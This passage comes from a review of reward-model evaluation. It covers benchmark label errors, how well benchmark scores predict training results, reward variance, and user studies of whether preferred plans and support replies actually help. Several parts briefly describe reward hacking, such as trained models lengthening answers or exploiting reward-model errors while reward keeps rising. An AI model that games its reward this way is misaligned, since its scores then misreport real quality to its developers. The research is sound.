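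As further support, the researchers report that three other language models disagreed with the human label about 37% of the time overall, 73–83% of the time on the errors Gemini had confirmed, and 87–95% when all three arbitrators agreed. They acknowledge that this disagreement may partly reflect tastes that language models share. In the programming test by Findeis and colleagues, every judge leaned toward the code that didn't work, which shows that agreement among models can be misleading. Arbitrators from three different companies are more independent than judges from one, but they were still trained on much of the same text.

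Language models can be better than people at judging facts. In another test by Findeis and colleagues, people comparing long factual answers chose the one without planted errors 77% of the time when they expressed a preference, and an AI judge with web search did so about 80% of the time. If the arbitrators agree that an answer contains a false date, someone can look up the date, but there is nothing comparable to look up if they agree that a rater should have preferred the gentler of two replies. In the second case, their agreement shows that the label is unusual by the standards of language models, but the rater may still have meant it.

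The best evidence that many of the suspect labels are odd comes from an experiment that used human choices as the standard. Song and colleagues ran the first stage of their search on HH-RLHF's training data and deleted everything it flagged, without consulting an arbitrator. A model trained on the remaining pairs matched 68.79% of the uncorrected test labels, up from 68.45% without the deletions. Reversing or deleting only the labels that Gemini had judged wrong raised the figure to 68.96%. These gains are small and come from a single training run each, but they suggest that the removed labels predicted other raters' choices poorly, which would be true of both mistakes and sincere minority opinions.

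Asking people again would help to distinguish labeling mistakes from pairs with no single right answer. Researchers could mix the 191 disputed pairs with undisputed ones and show them to several new raters, who would follow the original instructions for each pair. If nearly all the raters reversed a label, it was probably a mistake. If they split, the pair has no single right answer and doesn't belong in a benchmark that assumes one. Song and colleagues collected no new human labels, so even the 38 unanimous cases have been identified as errors only by three language models.

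## Whether preference and benchmark scores predict useful outcomes

A benchmark could have an entirely correct answer key and still be a poor guide to which reward model a developer should use. Psychologists call how well a score predicts an outside criterion its criterion validity.

Developers expect a reward model with a high benchmark score to produce a better assistant. When they train on people's choices, they also expect the chosen answers to help the people who receive them. Either expectation can be right when the other is wrong. For example, a benchmark might perfectly predict which reward model produces the assistant that parents like best, even if that assistant wrongly tells them honey is safe for babies.

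### From benchmark scores to trained models

Malik and colleagues checked *RewardBench 2* against both main uses of a reward model. For best-of-N sampling, they had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, write 16 answers to each question from seven existing tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. They then graded the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest for each question. Across the reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with these grades. The researchers chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that the reward model's choice mattered less.

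The reinforcement learning experiments used a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train the same language model with 17 different reward models. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. In the table, "matched" reward models are those built on a Tulu model and trained on the same kind of prompts that PPO used.

| Reward models | *RewardBench 2* score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
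|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three trained on reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two trained only on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The nine matched reward models' benchmark scores spanned 19 points, but the language models trained with them finished within 1.2 points of one another. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several training settings, which probably narrows the differences, because a run that later got worse is still scored by its best checkpoint.

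The reward models built on Llama scored highest on the benchmark and in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with them barely improved the Tulu language model. Llama and Tulu derive from the same base model, so a reward model and a language model can be poorly matched even when they share a base. The best-of-16 answers came from Tulu, so before PPO the Llama-based reward models could judge its answers well. The problem probably arises as training changes those answers, but the researchers didn't establish how. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the original model didn't fix the problem. The researchers advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

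As in the comparison with other benchmarks, the three models trained on reversed labels strongly affect the correlation. In the published scores, the correlation between *RewardBench 2* and the result after PPO is 0.72 across all 17 models, but −0.72 without those three. The correlation with the best-of-16 result also falls, but only to 0.66. The negative figure comes mostly from the five mismatched models, so it doesn't mean that a high score does harm. Among the nine matched models, the correlation is weak and the outcomes were almost the same, which left little to predict. The benchmark can be used to separate working reward models from broken ones, but these results don't show that it helps developers choose between working models, as they usually have to.

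Other benchmarks did no better. For the same 14 models, PPO results had a correlation of about −0.3 with scores on the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations and −0.7 with scores on its correctness part. The 2024 paper that introduced this benchmark had compared its scores with training results, but *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the comparison used direct preference optimization on a fixed set of answers. In PPO, the language model keeps writing new answers, so it has many more chances to produce ones that the reward model overrates.

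### Reward models that rank alike but teach differently

There is also a mathematical reason why accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than training results. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces it to reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model scores the answers a particular language model is likely to write.

Suppose a language model answers a prompt with A, B or C, each a third of the time, and almost never with D. Two reward models score the answers like this:

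| Answer | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Both rank the answers A, B, C, D, so they get the same score on any benchmark that checks only the order. In best-of-N sampling they always pick the same answer. Training, however, also uses the sizes of the gaps. In the simplest version, where the language model has a separate adjustable score for each answer and chooses more often those with higher scores, one training step changes each score by:

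step size × probability of the answer × (reward − average reward)

With a step size of 3, reward model 1 raises A's score by 0.3 and lowers C's by 0.3. The language model then writes A 43.7% of the time, up from 33.3%. Reward model 2 changes the same scores by only 0.02, and A rises to 34.0%. Nearly all of reward model 2's range separates D from the other responses, but the language model doesn't write D. The reward variance is 0.06 for reward model 1 and about 0.00027 for reward model 2.

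Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement, and this bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the average reward variance. The variances in the example differ by a factor of 225, so the bound is about six times higher for reward model 2. The actual slowdown can be worse, and in the example the first step with reward model 2 is 15 times smaller.

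A developer could fix the problem in this example by multiplying reward model 2's scores by 15. But a benchmark that records only the order of the answers wouldn't show that this is necessary, and the right multiplier could differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model's effect also depends on the language model being trained. If another language model often wrote D, training with reward model 2 would quickly stop it from doing so.

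To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, to define the true reward of every answer. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's choices and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The sixth therefore ranked every pair correctly, while the other five ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly. Yet training with the sixth raised the true reward significantly more slowly. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training with an inaccurate reward model even worked better than training directly on the true reward. The advantage disappears with longer training, because the true reward levels off sooner and may fall as the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

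After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the language model's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them designed so that its accuracy would not match how much the language model learned from it. The negative correlation therefore isn't typical, but the results show that a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a larger gain.

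High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance one raised its own scores fastest for every language model, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise correspondingly. Which of the four worked best depended on the language model.

### Errors that do little harm and errors that do a lot

A benchmark counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some wrong rankings hardly affect training and a few help. Suppose a language model writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. By the formula above, the first training step raises the mediocre answer's score about 26 times as much as the excellent one's, because the language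 model writes it much more often. Training can then stall for a long time, with the language model giving the mediocre answer nearly every time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would prevent this stall, since only the excellent answer would gain.

Shang and colleagues used this idea to revise the accuracy score. Their "harm-aware" version does not penalize a wrong ranking if the worse answer gets a lower reward than the language model's average answer, because training tends to make that answer less likely. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM in place of the true reward. The revised score usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were below 0.4 and some were negative.

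Lai and colleagues suspect that reward models with similar benchmark scores can also differ in why they pick the right answer. They studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. When the researchers used each to train the same language model, the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even though the reward it received kept rising. RRM-32B had more often picked the right answer for a bad reason. In one of the paper's examples, a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply has bullet points. A language model trained on such judgments might learn to use bullet points rather than express sympathy.

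They then scored reward models on how often they got both the choice and the reason right, with Gemini 3 Pro judging the reasons. This score correlated with training results at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. But much of the contrast comes from RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, the published figures give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the new score and 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy. Six models are too few to show which score is better, and three of them are variants of one model that the researchers were comparing with their own method. Still, checking reasons looks like a sensible way to catch a reward model like RRM-32B before training with it.

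A benchmark may also predict better if its prompts resemble those in the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a language model with 17 reward models on multilingual prompts. Scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while scores on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores predict best-of-N and PPO results better than those of other benchmarks. The makers of each benchmark chose the outcome it had to predict, so an independent test would be more convincing.

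Some failures would be hard to predict from any set of fixed answers. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training a language model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise reward scores by making answers longer, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Benchmark scores were related to quality overall, but susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more.

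### Whether people choose the plan that helps them

All these experiments judge the trained model by test scores or another model's ratings, so they don't show whether the answers people prefer help them. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly with Planorama, an interface where people solve problems by following plans that language models have written.

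The researchers took 150 multi-step math problems and 150 trivia questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, such as how many stars are on the flag of a singer's spouse's country. For each question, one of four language models wrote two different plans that listed the steps without revealing any answers. The 126 users saw both plans and chose the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. The software then gave them one of the two at random, whatever they had chosen, and showed it one step at a time. They had a calculator for math, a web search for trivia, and three minutes per question. Users made 5,584 comparisons and followed plans 4,388 times.

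Random assignment is the strength of this design. If people had followed the plans they chose, confident or able users might have chosen certain plans and then succeeded for reasons unrelated to the plan. Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because they would know the answer after trying the first.

Balepur and colleagues judged which plan was more helpful by whether a user's first answer was correct and, if so, how long it took. They ignored the time for wrong answers, since a user who fails slowly may be confused or just persistent. A skilled user may succeed even with a bad plan, so they fitted an item response model that estimates each user's skill and the difficulty of each combination of question and plan. Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so a difference in difficulty reflects the plans and not the question. The plan with the lower difficulty counts as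 more helpful.

They then checked how often various signals picked the more helpful plan, where guessing would give 50%:

| Signal | Math | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan most users preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| The plan GPT-4o judged more helpful | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| The plans that six reward models preferred | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

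No signal reached 63%. With 150 questions of each kind, sampling error is about 8 points either way, so the order of the signals is uncertain. Across both kinds of question, users' preferences were correct about 54% of the time, which could easily be chance.

The reward models often agreed with one another more than 80% of the time, far more than they agreed with the outcomes. They probably learned similar standards of helpfulness from similar training data. One of the six was ArmoRM, which the two studies of reward variance and harmful errors used as their true reward. It picked the more helpful plan 57% of the time for math and 52% for trivia. So its choices can't be used to measure what helps people, at least with plans like these, though this doesn't affect the mathematics of how training works.

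Some of the failure may lie in the measurement of helpfulness. Only about eight people followed each plan. If one plan has a true success rate of 75% and the other 65%, eight people per plan will identify the better one only about 67% of the time, so even a perfect predictor would score 67%. If all the pairs were like this, users' 54% would mean that they really chose the better plan about 61% of the time. Solving times add information, which makes this estimate generous to the users. (The paper reports perfect agreement on which plan was more helpful, but between repeated runs of the statistical model on the same data, which says nothing about whether new users would give the same result.)

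Another comparison avoids this problem. Users were randomly given either the plan they had chosen or the other one, and their accuracy and speed rarely differed between the two. A personalized reward model wouldn't help much here, because people were no better at choosing for themselves than for others.

Users preferred shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. These features predicted helpfulness poorly, although fewer and shorter steps did help somewhat with trivia. For a question about a film director's notable works, users preferred a plan to find his "biggest box office hit" over one to find his "major films". Five users who followed the preferred plan searched for that phrase and ended up on an irrelevant page. The preferred plan had a success rate of 67%, compared with 100% for the other.

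Checking the plans for correctness would also have missed many of these problems. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failures on the least helpful plans and found that most came from mistakes in carrying out valid steps. For example, one user had to multiply a price by the number of letters in "Jessica" and counted six instead of seven.

The experiment needed questions with clear right answers, so it used math and trivia, which limits how far its results generalize. The researchers had checked the plans for quality, so the two plans in a pair may often have been about equally good, and the study provides little evidence about choices between a good plan and a terrible one. It also measured helpfulness only by speed and accuracy, not by whether people learned anything or enjoyed the work.

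Users also chose between plans before trying them, so they had to predict how well each would work, and some flaws appeared only when a search failed. Raters who compare chat answers are in the same position when they judge a recipe or code without trying it. Preferences may predict benefit better for answers that people use just by reading them, such as jokes, but Planorama didn't test any such answers.

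### Emotional support with a hidden difference

Benefit is harder to measure when someone asks for comfort. *What Users Cannot See* examines the narrower question of whether helpfulness ratings reflect a difference in the model's behavior that might affect people later. The researchers collected 2,991 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times: once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

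Two other language models then scored nine behaviors in nearly 9,000 answers. The behaviors formed three groups: soothing, such as calling the person's feelings understandable; reframing, or offering another way to see the situation; and endorsing the person's own account of what happened and who was to blame. Both roles made the answers more soothing. Answers in the friend role endorsed more and reframed slightly less than answers without a role, while answers in the therapist role did the opposite.

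Next, 94 American adults each read one post with its three answers. Their average helpfulness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, were 2.73 without a role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. The difference between the friend and therapist was reliably below half a point, the threshold the researchers had set beforehand for treating them as equally helpful. The raters also looked for the nine behaviors and missed many of the endorsements that both clinically trained annotators had found, but they did better than chance at recognizing which role had produced an answer.

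The raters were reading replies to strangers, and nobody measured how the people who wrote the posts felt or acted afterward, so the study doesn't show that people can't tell good support from bad. Endorsement can also be right, as when someone has been treated unfairly. Even the trained annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement (0.40, where 1 is perfect), and the 60% detection rate is based on 30 cases. The friend and therapist received similar ratings, but they differed by only about a third of a standard deviation in endorsement, so a rater who disliked it might have lowered the friend's score by too little to notice.

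In the earlier experiments, people gave higher ratings to answers that took their side, but became less willing to repair a conflict. These experiments come closer to measuring a useful outcome, but that willingness is only an intention, and repairing a relationship isn't always good for someone. A stronger test would randomly assign people to different styles of support for several weeks and then ask how they and their relationships were doing.

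### The wrong measurement or the wrong target

When a preference label fails to predict a benefit, it may measure preference badly, or it may accurately measure a preference for something else. Planorama offers some evidence for the second explanation. GPT-4o matched the majority's choice 67% to 69% of the time, and a plan's length predicted its popularity. Neither would have happened if users had chosen at random. Their choices recorded fairly consistently which plan looked more helpful. In Kane's terms, the faulty inference is from "people judge this helpful" to "this helps them".

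Users had to say which plan would help, not which they liked, so many of the choices were probably mistaken predictions by people who wanted to solve the problem. But someone might choose a short plan because it's less tedious, and accept a slightly greater risk of getting a trivia question wrong. For that person the label is accurate, and speed and accuracy don't cover everything that matters to them. Balepur and colleagues warn that an assistant optimized only for measured helpfulness could become paternalistic.

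The same distinction applies to reward model benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* scores predict performance in best-of-N sampling, which suggests that the benchmark is a good measure of how well a reward model ranks answers. Their low correlation with PPO results doesn't contradict this, because reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between rewards and on the language model in training, and a single accuracy score covers neither. A trial run with the developer's own language model might account for these factors, but improving the benchmark's labels wouldn't.

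For preferences, researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by showing raters how other people had fared with each plan and asking them to choose again. Raters who switched to the more successful plan would have wanted help but misjudged which plan would provide it, so a developer could improve the labels by showing raters the results. Raters who kept their choice would have wanted something the success rate didn't measure, and the developer would need to ask them what it was.
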